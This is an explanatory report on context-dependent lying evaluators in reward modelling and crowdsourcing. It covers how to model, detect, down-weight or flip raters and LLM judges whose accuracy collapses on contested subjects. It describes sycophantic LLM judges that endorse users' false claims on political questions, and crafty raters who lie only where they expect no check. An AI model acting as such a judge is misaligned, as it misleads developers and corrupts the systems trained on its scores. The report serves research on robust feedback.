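# Evaluators That Are Honest in Some Contexts and Lie in Others: Modelling, Detecting and Filtering Them

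## What a context-dependent liar is

A context-dependent liar is a person or AI model that judges one kind of case truthfully and gives systematically false answers about another. Such liars matter in machine learning because developers train and test many AI systems on the judgements of groups of raters, and they rarely know which judgements are true. Random mistakes tend to average out over enough ratings, but mistakes that all lean the same way on the same subject do not, and a system trained on them learns something false about that subject.

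### How a system learns from its evaluators

The best-known way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes as a loop. A language model writes two candidate answers to the same prompt, and a human evaluator picks the better one. From many such picks the developers train a reward model: a second model, usually a neural network, that gives every answer a number and so predicts which of two answers an evaluator would prefer. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

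$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal numbers give a chance of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The developers then adjust the language model so that, in the account of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), preferred answers become more probable and the others less so. Some systems do without the reward model. They take an action, collect scores for it from several evaluators, and learn from those scores which action to take the next time a similar situation comes up.

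That formula has no term for truth. If evaluators prefer a false answer on some subject, the reward model that best fits their choices rates the false answer higher. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the true reward of an action, which the learner never observes during training, from the scores that evaluators report. They call treating these scores as the true reward a "dogma" of the field. In their view, the dogma is harmless in a physics simulator, where the environment supplies the reward, but fails where the reward is somebody's opinion.

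Human experts remain the gold standard for judging text, but *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) calls them prohibitively costly and slow, and developers now often use language-model judges, which are language models instructed to score, criticise or rank the outputs of other models. This report uses "evaluator" (or "source") for both human raters and model judges. The "context" of a case is whatever anyone can observe about it before knowing the right answer, such as its subject, its wording, who is asking and what is at stake.

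When several evaluators judge each case, a developer can average their answers, take the majority vote, or give more weight to some evaluators than others. Much of the thinking on weights comes from crowdsourcing, in which companies pay many people online small sums to label images or text. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) describes the basic method, which is to infer a worker's reliability by comparing their answers with other people's answers to the same questions, then use it to weight the worker's answers to other questions. This produces a global trust score, a single number for an evaluator's reliability that applies in every context. Pipelines built on model judges often do less than this. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most of them either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply a rule of thumb,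 such as pooling the judge's replies to several wordings of the prompt. The paper reports that results suffer most when the judge performs unevenly across the cases.

### The "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, use the name "Jekyll & Hyde" problem for evaluators that are honest in some contexts and not in others. Their example is an evaluator that answers objective questions, such as mathematics, honestly but agrees with whatever the user already believes on political topics. The name comes from Robert Louis Stevenson's 1886 novella, in which the respectable Dr Jekyll and the murderous Mr Hyde are the same man. Their *Objective Decoupling*, released the month before, gave each evaluator a single trust weight, though it noted that an evaluator might turn lazy or sycophantic "in specific regions". The later paper proposes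 learning where each evaluator can be trusted.

The comparison with the novella is inexact because Jekyll's transformations eventually happen against his will and without warning. The evaluator's switch depends on the case it is evaluating, so an observer who knows which features trigger the switch can predict it.

Agreement with the user is one form of sycophancy. Following earlier work, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) defines sycophancy as a language model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. In an arithmetic example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and a sycophantic model repeats the 5. The "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator would correct it to 6. But if the same user made a false claim about, say, whether unemployment rose under some government, the evaluator would mark the claim as right.

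An evaluator can be a context-dependent liar only on questions that have a true answer, as the unemployment question does. Nobody can be systematically false about a matter of taste, and many political questions are partly matters of taste. Developers often check raters with "gold" questions, whose answers they know in advance, and this method has the same limit. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) points out that it makes no sense for a task such as drawing an interesting picture, where many different responses are equally good. In what follows, a "contested" subject is one on which people disagree although a true answer exists.

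The meaning of "sycophancy" varies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions a pair of researchers who replaced the word with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. *Learning When to Trust* uses it in three ways: for agreement with the user in the introduction, for agreement with the social consensus in the formal definition, and for evaluators who praise everything in the experiment. These are different behaviours and they leave different traces, so "context-dependent liar" is a safer term. It refers only to where an evaluator is right and where it is wrong. An evaluator's trust region is the set of contexts in which its bias stays within a tolerance set by the developer, and its lying region is all other contexts.

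### Six raters

For example, six raters mark a system's answers as right or wrong. Of these answers, 90% are routine and 10% concern a contested subject.

- Three raters are honest. Each gives the correct mark 80% of the time, on every subject.
- Three raters are context-dependent liars. Each gives the correct mark 95% of the time on routine answers and 5% of the time on contested ones.

The developer sees each answer's subject and its six marks, but doesn't know whether the answer is right or which raters belong to which group. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the raters' errors are independent. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are contested. An honest rater marks about 20 of those wrongly, and a liar about 95.

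Being wrong 95 times in 100 on a two-way question takes skill, since a coin would be wrong only about 50 times. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) models a crowd worker's skill separately from the worker's intention. A worker can solve a question with probability $s$, and otherwise guesses among the $K$ possible answers. An honest worker is then correct with probability $s + (1-s)/K$. A malicious worker who can solve the question deliberately gives a wrong answer, so malicious workers are correct with probability $(1-s)/K$. With $K = 2$ and $s = 0.9$, the two formulas give 95% and 5%, which are the liars' two rates. The liars in the example behave like people who are equally skilled on both kinds of answer, but use that skill to be right on one kind and wrong on the other. By the same formula, the honest raters,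 at 80%, have a skill of only 0.6, so they are less skilled than the liars.

### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Suppose a seventh rater joins the six, and an observer can check this rater's marks against the truth. The table gives the share of marks the observer would find correct for each kind of rater. The figures are illustrative and are for a system that gives the right answer half the time.

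| Seventh rater | Routine answers | Contested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent liar | 95% | 5% |
| Uniformly dishonest source | 5% | 5% |
| Evaluator without expertise in the contested subject | 95% | about 50% |
| Yes-man | 50% | 50% |
| Source that changes over time | 95% before some date, 5% after | 95% before the same date, 5% after |

A uniformly dishonest source gives false answers at the same rate in every context, so an observer can expose it with a few checks on whichever subject is easiest to check. When a question has only two possible answers, such a source is even useful, because reversing the answers of someone who is wrong 95% of the time makes them right 95% of the time. Kurve and colleagues use malicious workers in much this way to improve the crowd's accuracy. Reversing all of a context-dependent liar's answers would spoil the honest ones it gives in routine contexts.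 Ghasemi and Crowley argue that the usual methods for robust learning are designed for uniform sources. Those methods treat evaluators as good throughout, bad throughout, or corrupt up to some fixed total amount.

An evaluator who lacks expertise in one area also has a record that depends on the subject, and is the easiest kind to confuse with a liar. Subramanian (2016) notes in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* that some items are easier for certain annotators than for others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge could move by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. The direction of the errors distinguishes lying from ignorance, because a liar's accuracy falls far below chance, while an ignorant evaluator's guesses scatter around it.

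The distinction between a liar and a guesser is less clean than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, people who lack expertise often hold a confident misconception instead of guessing, and a shared misconception produces exactly the same record as lying. Ghasemi and Crowley's definition covers this case, since it counts both incompetence in a region and sycophancy as forms of context-dependent bias. Second, a sycophant can look like a guesser. An evaluator that agrees with the user is wrong only as often as the user is, so if half of the users hold the true view on the contested subject, a perfect sycophant scores 50% there. To tell the two apart, the observer has to split the contested cases by the user's opinion. The sycophant is always right for users with the true view and always wrong for the others, while a guesser stays at 50% in both groups. The context therefore includes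 the user's opinion as well as the subject, and this evaluator's lying region is only the part of "politics" where the user holds the false view.

The yes-man gives a high score to everything. In crowdsourcing, this is the worker who always picks the same label. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) removes such workers before the analysis, partly by looking for people who constantly disagree with the rest. An observer can spot a yes-man with almost no knowledge of the correct answers, because the scores never vary. A spammer, who answers at random to collect the fee, gives varying scores that are unrelated to the question. The yes-man also differs from a sycophant in ignoring the user's opinion rather than following it. In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, five of the ten evaluators are yes-men, although they are labelled "sycophants". Three more are contextual liars,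 who report the truth in one half of the space of contexts and the reverse of it in the other, and the remaining two are honest.

When a source changes over time, its reliability changes on every subject at the same date. The change need not be a turn to dishonesty. A company may replace the model behind its judge with a newer release, a case that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines by running four successive releases of one model family, MiniMax-M2 to M2.7, as judges. A source that changes over time can be hard to tell apart from a context-dependent liar. If contested cases arrive in a burst, for instance in the weeks before an election, a context-dependent liar will seem to have become unreliable in those weeks and recovered afterwards. Comparing routine and contested answers from the same week shows whether reliability varied with the subject or the date.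 An evaluator can also do both, lying within a region whose boundary moves over time. The analysis in *Learning When to Trust* excludes that case by treating each evaluator's boundary as fixed.

### Does a liar have to mean it?

The earlier model closest to the "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator is a worker who cheats deliberately. Kurve and colleagues describe a simple malicious worker and a "crafty" one who wants to avoid detection. The crafty worker answers easy tasks correctly, gives false answers to harder tasks they can solve, and guesses at tasks they can't. In this model, whether the crafty worker lies depends only on the task's difficulty, and the experiments covered only the simple malicious worker. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) is more general because it allows adversaries to look at each item before answering and to deviate in any way from a fixed pattern of errors.

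Ghasemi and Crowley keep some of this language and describe evaluators as "strategically" biased, but their mathematics doesn't depend on it. They model an evaluator's bias as a function of the case and the action, and a bribe, a sincere false belief or a flaw in a model's training could each produce the same function. Language-model judges are the clearest examples of evaluators that show a lying pattern without any intent to deceive. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists their recurring biases, including ones related to an answer's length and position. A judge that favours the longer of two answers will tend to be wrong wherever the false answer is longer, and nobody would attribute that to a plan. "Liar" therefore describes the pattern of answers, whatever the motive.

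Motive still matters in practice for predicting what the evaluator will do when somebody checks it. A judge with a length bias has the same bias on a test question, but a crafty worker who recognises the test will answer it correctly, so Kurve and colleagues have to assume that their workers cannot tell which tasks have known answers.

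## Writing down a model of such a source

A model of an evaluator can leave out motives and describe only how its scores differ from the truth. If the evaluator lies only in some contexts, the model must also let that difference depend on the case.

### Reward, bias and noise

Ghasemi and Crowley split the score that evaluator $m$ gives into three parts:

$$y_m = R^*(x,a) + \beta_m(x,a) + \eta_m.$$

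The context $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the case, and $a$ is the action the system took, such as giving a particular answer. The parts are as follows:

- $R^*(x,a)$ is the true reward, a number between 0 and 1.
- $\beta_m(x,a)$ is the bias, the amount by which this evaluator's score is off on average for that action in that context. It is a fixed function, so the same case always produces the same bias.
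- $\eta_m$ is the noise, which is drawn afresh for every score. It averages to zero, and its extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution would make them.

The learner sees only the sum of the true reward and the bias. Adding 0.3 to the true reward and subtracting 0.3 from every bias would leave all the scores unchanged, so the equation that describes a lying evaluator is not enough to identify one.

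The trust function turns the bias into a verdict on each context:

$$\tau_m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sup_a |\beta_m(x,a)| \le \epsilon_{\text{tol}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sup_a$ means the largest value over all actions, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the developer's tolerance, so the function equals 1 throughout the trust region. The rule is strict, but it uses the largest bias rather than the average because an evaluator that scores four actions correctly and overrates the fifth could lead a system to choose the fifth every time.

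For example, an evaluator might tell the truth in one half-space and invert the reward in the other. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line when the context has two features and a plane when it has three. Formally, it is the set of contexts with $w \cdot x + b > 0$ for some fixed weights $w$ and number $b$. Inverting the reward means reporting $1 - R^*$ on average, so the bias in the lying half is $\beta = 1 - 2R^*$. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. In the honest half, the evaluator's scores average 0.9 and 0.4. In the lying half, the biases are −0.8 and +0.2, both larger in size than a tolerance of 0.1. The scores there average 0.1 and 0.6, so a system that relies on them picks the worse action and loses 0.5 in reward each time.

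The trust function doesn't always separate the contexts where the evaluator lies from those where it is honest. If both actions had true rewards close to 0.5, say 0.53 and 0.48, inversion would give 0.47 and 0.52. The biases would be −0.06 and +0.04, so the context would count as trusted even though the evaluator ranks the two actions in the wrong order. This does little harm, because under inversion two actions can both stay within tolerance only if their true rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$. Conversely, if a harsh evaluator takes 0.2 off every score, the trust function rejects that evaluator everywhere, even though it always ranks the actions correctly.

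Right-or-wrong marks need a looser tolerance than scores on a scale. If "right" is coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the three honest raters, who are each correct 80% of the time, give correct answers an average mark of 0.8 and false ones 0.2. Their bias is therefore 0.2 in size on every subject, because a mark that should be 1 can only err downwards. The liars' bias is 0.05 in size on routine answers and 0.95 on contested ones. A tolerance of 0.1 would exclude the honest raters on every subject, while 0.25 admits them on every subject and the liars only on routine answers.

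### One table of error rates

The oldest model in common use dates from 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene estimated error rates from conflicting answers to medical questions. It gives each annotator (a person who labels data) a confusion matrix, a table of error rates. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023), which combines such a table with a neural network, defines each entry as the probability that the annotator reports one label when another is the true one. With two labels, the table has two free numbers, the rate at which the annotator calls right answers right and the rate at which they call wrong answers right.

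Those two numbers describe several kinds of bad evaluator well. For a yes-man, both are 100%. For a source that is wrong 95% of the time on every subject, they are 5% and 95%, so under the model its "right" counts as evidence for "wrong". But the table doesn't include the subject of the answer. A context-dependent liar's table can only average its error rates on routine and contested subjects, weighted by how often each comes up, which describes somebody who makes occasional mistakes about everything. Ghasemi and Crowley reject the model for this reason, calling its notion of reliability static.

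Current methods for language models often keep the restriction. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates confusion matrices for annotators together with the hidden true preferences. It observes that annotators disagree most on controversial or subjective topics, yet its matrices belong to annotators and not to annotators on a given topic. Others use even fewer numbers. In the common approach that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews, each annotator has one reliability parameter $b_m$, which multiplies the difference in reward between two answers:

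$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(b_m\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big).$$

A large $b_m$ describes someone who nearly always picks the better answer, zero describes someone who picks at random, and a negative value describes someone who prefers the worse answer. The review itself notes that the parameter stays the same in all contexts.

### Reliability that depends on the case

Yan, Rosales and colleagues dropped the assumption that an annotator is equally accurate on every input in *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010). They did so because radiologists label blurry images less accurately than sharp ones, and blur affects some radiologists more than others. Largely the same group gave the fullest account of the model in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013).

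The model has two parts. A classifier gives the probability $p(z \mid x)$ that the true label is $z$, given the input $x$. Then each annotator has a function that says how reliable they are on that input. In the Gaussian version, annotator $m$'s label follows a normal distribution centred on the true label, with a spread of

$$v_m(x) = \sigma(w_m \cdot x + \gamma_m),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model. The weights $w_m$ determine which features make this annotator less reliable, and $\gamma_m$ sets the overall level.

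Neither the true labels nor the weights are known, so the authors use expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between two steps:

1. *Expectation.* Hold the weights fixed and calculate how probable each possible true label is for every case, as $\tilde p(z) \propto p(z \mid x)\prod_m p(y_m \mid x, z)$. The product runs over the annotators who labelled the case.
2. *Maximisation.* Hold those probabilities fixed and adjust the classifier and the annotators' weights so that the observed labels become as likely as possible. No formula gives the best weights directly, so a numerical search finds them.

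The two steps repeat until the weights stop moving.

The Gaussian version cannot describe a liar. With labels 0 and 1, a correct label sits at the centre of the distribution and an incorrect one sits at a distance of 1. Rescaling the two densities so that they add up to 1 gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/(2v^2)}}.$$

The logistic function keeps the spread $v$ below 1, so the accuracy never falls below $1/(1+e^{-1/2})$, or about 62%, and the correct label is always the more likely one. In Ghasemi and Crowley's terms, the bias is zero everywhere and only the amount of noise depends on the context. The model describes a tired radiologist with a blurry image reasonably well, but it can't describe a rater who is wrong 95 times in 100.

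Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, mention an alternative for binary labels, which the 2013 paper develops. This Bernoulli version models the probability of a correct label directly, as $q_m(x) = \sigma(w_m \cdot x + \gamma_m)$, and this probability can fall below one half. If $x$ is 0 for a routine answer and 1 for a contested one, two parameters, $\gamma = 2.94$ and $w = -5.89$, are enough to describe a liar from the example, who has a 95% chance of labelling a routine answer correctly and a 5% chance on a contested one.

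The expectation step then adds $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ to the log-odds of the label each mark supports, so a liar's mark counts against that label when $q$ is below one half. If the odds start even and the three honest raters mark a contested answer right while the three liars mark it wrong, the honest marks add $3 \times 1.39$ to the log-odds of "right". The liars' marks, counted in reverse, add another $3 \times 2.94$, which brings the odds that the answer is right to about 439,000 to 1. If the model applied the liars' routine accuracy to the same six marks, the odds would be 107 to 1 against. Such long odds depend on the model's assumption that annotators err independently given the input and the true label. Three copies of one model judge would violate this assumption and should get little more weight than a single copy.

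The experiments in the 2013 paper tested uneven competence. Each of five simulated annotators was perfect on one cluster of cases and wrong 35% of the time on the rest. Although each annotator was only a little better than chance overall, the models produced a classifier with an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of around 0.9. They also outperformed each of three doctors on 75 breast-imaging cases with biopsy results. The paper included adversaries, but they flipped the true label with the same probability on every case, and more sophisticated behaviour was out of scope. The Bernoulli version can represent a context-dependent liar, but these experiments did not test it on one.

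### Models for text

Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, extended the idea to text and to more than two labels. One neural network predicts the true label and another predicts the chance $r$ that a given annotator is reliable on a given text. A reliable annotator gives the true label, and an unreliable one picks a label at random. With $K$ labels, the annotator is correct with probability $r + (1-r)/K$, the same formula that Kurve and colleagues used for an honest worker of skill $r$. The worst evaluator this model can describe is one who guesses at random, which gives 50% accuracy on a two-way question.

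Li and colleagues nevertheless tested it on simulated annotators, one of whom deliberately gave wrong labels 80% of the time. On short questions with six possible categories, the best version had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 99.0, compared with 98.3 for Dawid and Skene's method and 78.8 for majority voting. This is weak evidence about liars, because the adversary was equally dishonest on every subject and another annotator was 95% accurate. On real labels from 164 crowd workers, the lead over Dawid and Skene's method was smaller, at 93.0 to 92.6.

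The most expressive later models return to the confusion matrix but give each annotator a different one for each case. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes it as $A_m(x)$, whose entries are the probabilities that annotator $m$ reports label $k$ when the truth is $k'$ and the input is $x$. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) uses a neural network to estimate such a matrix for every pair of annotator and case, and can predict an annotator's performance on cases they have not labelled. Such a matrix can have 95% on its diagonal for arithmetic and 5% for politics, so it can represent the liar, including one who errs mostly in one direction. But being able to represent a liar doesn't mean the model has been tested on one. To simulate noisy annotators, *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) draws each case's error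 rate from a normal distribution around one chosen average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an upper limit. Such a simulation would almost never produce an annotator with error rates of 5% on one subject and 95% on another.

Newer methods for model judges are not always more expressive. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models a judge's log-odds of preferring one of two candidates as $a_j q_i + b_j$ plus adjustments for the conditions of the test. $q_i$ measures how strongly the panel of judges prefers that candidate on item $i$, and the slope $a_j$, which is the same on every item, measures how closely judge $j$ follows the panel. The adjustments push a judge's verdicts towards one candidate, but they can't reverse the verdicts on one subject only, so the model would treat a liar's contested verdicts as unexplained noise. It also measures judges by their agreement with the panel,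 not by their correctness.

| Model | An evaluator's accuracy depends on | Lowest accuracy with two labels | Can it describe a context-dependent liar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | The true label | 0% | No, only a source that lies everywhere |
| Yan and colleagues, Gaussian | The input | About 62% | No |
| Yan and colleagues, Bernoulli | The input | 0% | Yes, if a flat boundary fits the lying region |
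| Li and colleagues | The input | 50% | No, only a guesser |
| *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* | The input and the true label | 0% | Yes |

### What an inverted source is worth

Information theory gives a way to compare evaluators. For a question with two equally likely answers, a mark that is correct with probability $p$ provides

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where 1 bit would settle the question. Exchanging $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a source that is correct 5% of the time provides as much information as one that is correct 95% of the time, about 0.71 bits. An honest rater at 80% provides about 0.28 bits. On contested answers, then, each liar in the example is worth roughly two and a half honest raters to a developer who knows what the liar is doing.

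A yes-man marks every answer "right", so their mark doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. Reversing the mark doesn't help, because it would then always be "wrong". Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored how unpredictable an annotator's labels are, given everyone else's. The score was highest for annotators who flipped the true label half the time, and it fell symmetrically as the flip rate moved towards never or always. An annotator who was always wrong therefore scored about the same as one who was always right.

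All of this depends on knowing where the lying region is. If a developer thinks a subject is equally likely to fall inside or outside a liar's region, the chance that any one mark is correct is the average of 95% and 5%, or 50%, so the mark provides zero bits of information.

The symmetry also fails for the original "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator, which repeats the user's opinion on political questions. Once the developer knows that opinion, the evaluator's answer adds no information, like a yes-man's. Reversing the answer gives the opposite of the user's opinion, which is no better a guide to the truth. Reversing helps only when the evaluator knows the true answer and reports the other one, as Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated liars do.

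A deliberate liar reveals less when a question has more than two possible answers. If six answers are equally likely, a source that always picks a wrong one at random rules out only the answer it gives. This provides about 0.26 bits of information, compared with 2.58 bits from a source that is always right.

### Dropping, down-weighting or flipping

The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) lists a developer's options for each expert. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts these options on one scale by giving each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The annotator's label matches the true preference with probability $w$ and is its opposite with probability $1-w$. The developer believes the label at $w = 1$, ignores it at $w = \tfrac12$, and reverses it at $w = 0$. Weights between $\tfrac12$ and 1 reduce the label's influence without reversing it. With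 a free weight for each comparison, the model could account for any data, so the method needs most comparisons to be reliable.

Other methods use only part of that scale. *AGORA* (2026) gives each model judge one weight and shrinks the weights of uninformative judges towards zero. *VoirDire* (2026) gives some judges negative weights, so it can reverse a judge's answers, but only on every subject at once. Ghasemi and Crowley's own algorithm varies its weights with the context but keeps them between 0 and 1, so it can ignore a liar on contested answers but cannot make use of the liar's answers by reversing them.

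Ignoring a liar is often more sensible than reversing its marks, because reversal is risky. Suppose the developer combines all six raters' marks on a contested answer. If the developer drops the three liars, the majority of the honest raters is correct 89.6% of the time. If the developer instead reverses the liars' marks and weights everyone by their accuracy, the result is correct about 99.5% of the time when the subject is inside the liars' region. But if the subject is outside it, reversal turns three excellent raters into terrible ones, and the result is correct less than 8% of the time. On these numbers, reversing all three at full strength beats dropping them only when the developer is at least 89% sure that the subject is inside the region.

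A developer who is unsure whether an evaluator is lying can weight it by its expected accuracy $q$. If the chance of being inside the lying region is 30%, $q$ is 68%, and the weight $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ falls from 2.94 to 0.75. At 50% the weight is zero, and above that it is negative. A negative weight carries the risk that a malicious rater discovers the reversal and starts telling the truth.

### Drawing the lying region

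To use any of these weights, the developer needs a way to describe the region. Richer descriptions can fit a more intricate pattern of lying, but they have more numbers to estimate. A standard measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. For a family of regions, it is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for every way of labelling them "inside" or "outside", some region in the family matches the labels.

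Half-spaces in two dimensions have a VC dimension of 3. A straight line can divide three points in all eight possible ways if they are not in a row, but it cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. For example, a line cannot separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two, because the centre of the square lies midway between both pairs and would have to be on both sides of the line. With $d$ features the VC dimension is $d+1$, so it is 21 in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, where the contexts have 20 features.

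The square could describe a realistic evaluator, such as one who lies about taxes to left-wing users and about crime to right-wing users. With the subject on one axis and the user's politics on the other, the lies occupy two opposite corners. A half-space cannot represent this region unless the model includes one extra feature for the combination of subject and politics.

| Way to draw the region | Numbers per evaluator | VC dimension |
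|---|---|---|
| $C$ fixed categories | $C$ | $C$ |
| Half-space over $d$ features | $d+1$ | $d+1$ |
| Tree with $L$ leaves | About $3L$ | At least $L$ |
| Half-space in an embedding of $D$ numbers | $D+1$ | $D+1$ |

**Fixed categories** are the simplest model. The developer keeps a separate accuracy, or a separate Dawid–Skene table, for each evaluator on each subject. The lying region can be any combination of categories, including opposite corners. But two subjects, two user opinions and three levels of stakes make 12 cells, and each cell needs its own data. A half-space over the same features needs only five numbers (one for the subject, one for the opinion, two for the stakes and one for the position of the boundary), because it assumes that the features' effects are additive.

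A **tree** sorts texts through a series of splits, each defined by a feature and a threshold, such as whether the text is longer than some limit. It assigns a reliability to each final group, or leaf. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts the reliability of model judges from measurable properties of the text, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small trees. When the task was to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source, every judge did worse on longer texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did especially badly on them because it often gave the top score to summaries with unsupported content. The predictors captured this weakness, and the system selected that judge least often where it was unreliable. Long texts are a rare example of a region found in real judges that can be described in a few words.

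An **embedding** is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or image, arranged so that similar items lie close together. It can capture a subject that nobody thought to list as a category. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) used an early version of the idea, placing images in an abstract space and describing each annotator by competence, expertise and bias. But embeddings require many more weights. With an embedding of 768 numbers, a half-space needs 769 weights per evaluator, or 4,614 for six raters, where two fixed subjects would need 12. Li and colleagues reduce the number of weights by having all the annotators share one reliability network, which takes the annotator's identity as an input. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* has an option to stop reliability from depending on the case, which can help when each annotator has labelled only a few items.

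## Why a good overall record does not clear a source

In the example with six raters, a global trust score ranks the liars above the honest raters. A developer may prefer such a score because estimating a lying region for every evaluator takes a lot of data.

### What an average hides

Since only a tenth of the answers are contested, a liar's overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86,$$

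against 0.80 for an honest rater. A developer who tests all six on a random sample of answers and removes the worst half will tend to remove the honest raters. A longer test only makes this more certain. On 100 random answers, a given liar outscores a given honest rater about 85% of the time, and on 1,000 answers almost always.

The 86% is accurate only as an average. A liar marks about 860 of every 1,000 answers correctly, so a developer who treats 86% as the chance that any one mark is correct will find that it matches the record. But that figure is 9 points too low for a routine answer and 81 points too high for a contested one. Ghasemi and Crowley warn of the same effect in a system that learns from such scores. If the system keeps one trust score per source, it can go wrong in exactly the contexts where false evaluators dominate and still look well calibrated on average.

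The score does more damage when the developer uses it to weight votes. The liars' accuracy of 86% gives each of them a log-odds weight of 1.82, while the honest raters' 80% gives each of them 1.39. On a typical contested answer, the three honest raters give one mark and the three liars give the other. An unweighted vote would be tied, but the liars win the weighted vote by 5.4 to 4.2. The table shows how often the combined verdict is correct.

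| How the developer combines the marks | Routine answers | Contested answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all six, with a coin toss for ties | 98.7% | 32.2% | 92.0% |
| All six, weighted by overall accuracy | 99.5% | 7.7% | 90.3% |
| The three raters with the best records (the liars) | 99.3% | 0.7% | 89.4% |
| The three honest raters | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| All six, weighted, on routine answers; honest raters only on contested ones | 99.5% | 89.6% | 98.5% |

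Weighting by overall accuracy adds less than one point on routine answers and subtracts about 24 points on contested ones. The last column barely shows this loss. A panel of three liars is almost always wrong about the contested subject, yet its overall accuracy is within 0.2 points of the honest panel's.

Many developers have no test questions and instead score raters by how often they agree with one another. This produces the same ranking. On average, a liar agrees with the other five raters about 79% of the time, and an honest rater about 70%. The liars raise each other's scores because any two of them give the same mark on about 90% of answers, including the contested answers that both mark wrongly.

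The result depends on how rare the contested subject is. If that subject makes up a share $c$ of the test, a liar scores $0.95 - 0.9c$, which stays above 80% until $c$ reaches one sixth. If the test had equal numbers of routine and contested answers, liars would score 50% and the developer would notice immediately, but a developer who knew to build that test would already suspect that sources were lying about the subject.

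A rater who is wrong 95% of the time on every subject is easy to detect with five test questions. This rater gets at least four wrong about 98% of the time, while an honest rater does so less than 1% of the time. The developer can then reverse the rater's marks by giving them a weight of −2.94. Five questions will often miss a context-dependent liar, however. If the developer draws them at random, there is a 59% chance that none is contested, and the liar will then probably look like an excellent rater.

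### One weight per source, corrected by checks

A trust score can also change as evidence comes in. In February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley proposed such a method, Epistemic Source Alignment, for settings in which most evaluators are biased. They start from a result about learning without it. Suppose the evaluators' average score is highest for an action whose true reward is $\Delta$ below that of the best action. A learning algorithm that is good at finding the highest-scoring action will soon choose it almost every time, and a more efficient one does no better, since it settles on the wrong action sooner. Over $T$ rounds, the true loss is at least about $T\Delta$, minus a correction that grows only a little faster than $\sqrt{T}$. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the loss is roughly 2,500 over 5,000 rounds.

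The proposed remedy relies on what Ghasemi and Crowley call axioms. These are facts that the system can verify without asking the evaluators, such as a hard safety constraint, a physical constant or a point of logic. An axiom says too little to train on, but the system can use it to audit the people and models who provide the training signal. All evaluators start with equal weights, and each round goes as follows:

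1. The system acts, and each evaluator $m$ reports a score $y_m$.
2. With a small probability, 10% in the main experiments, the system also looks up the axiom's value $z$ for that action. Each evaluator's loss is the distance between the two numbers, $\ell_m = |y_m - z|$.
3. After such an audit, the system multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\ell_m)$ and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number $\eta$ sets how heavily one bad score counts.
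4. The system learns from the weighted average of the scores.

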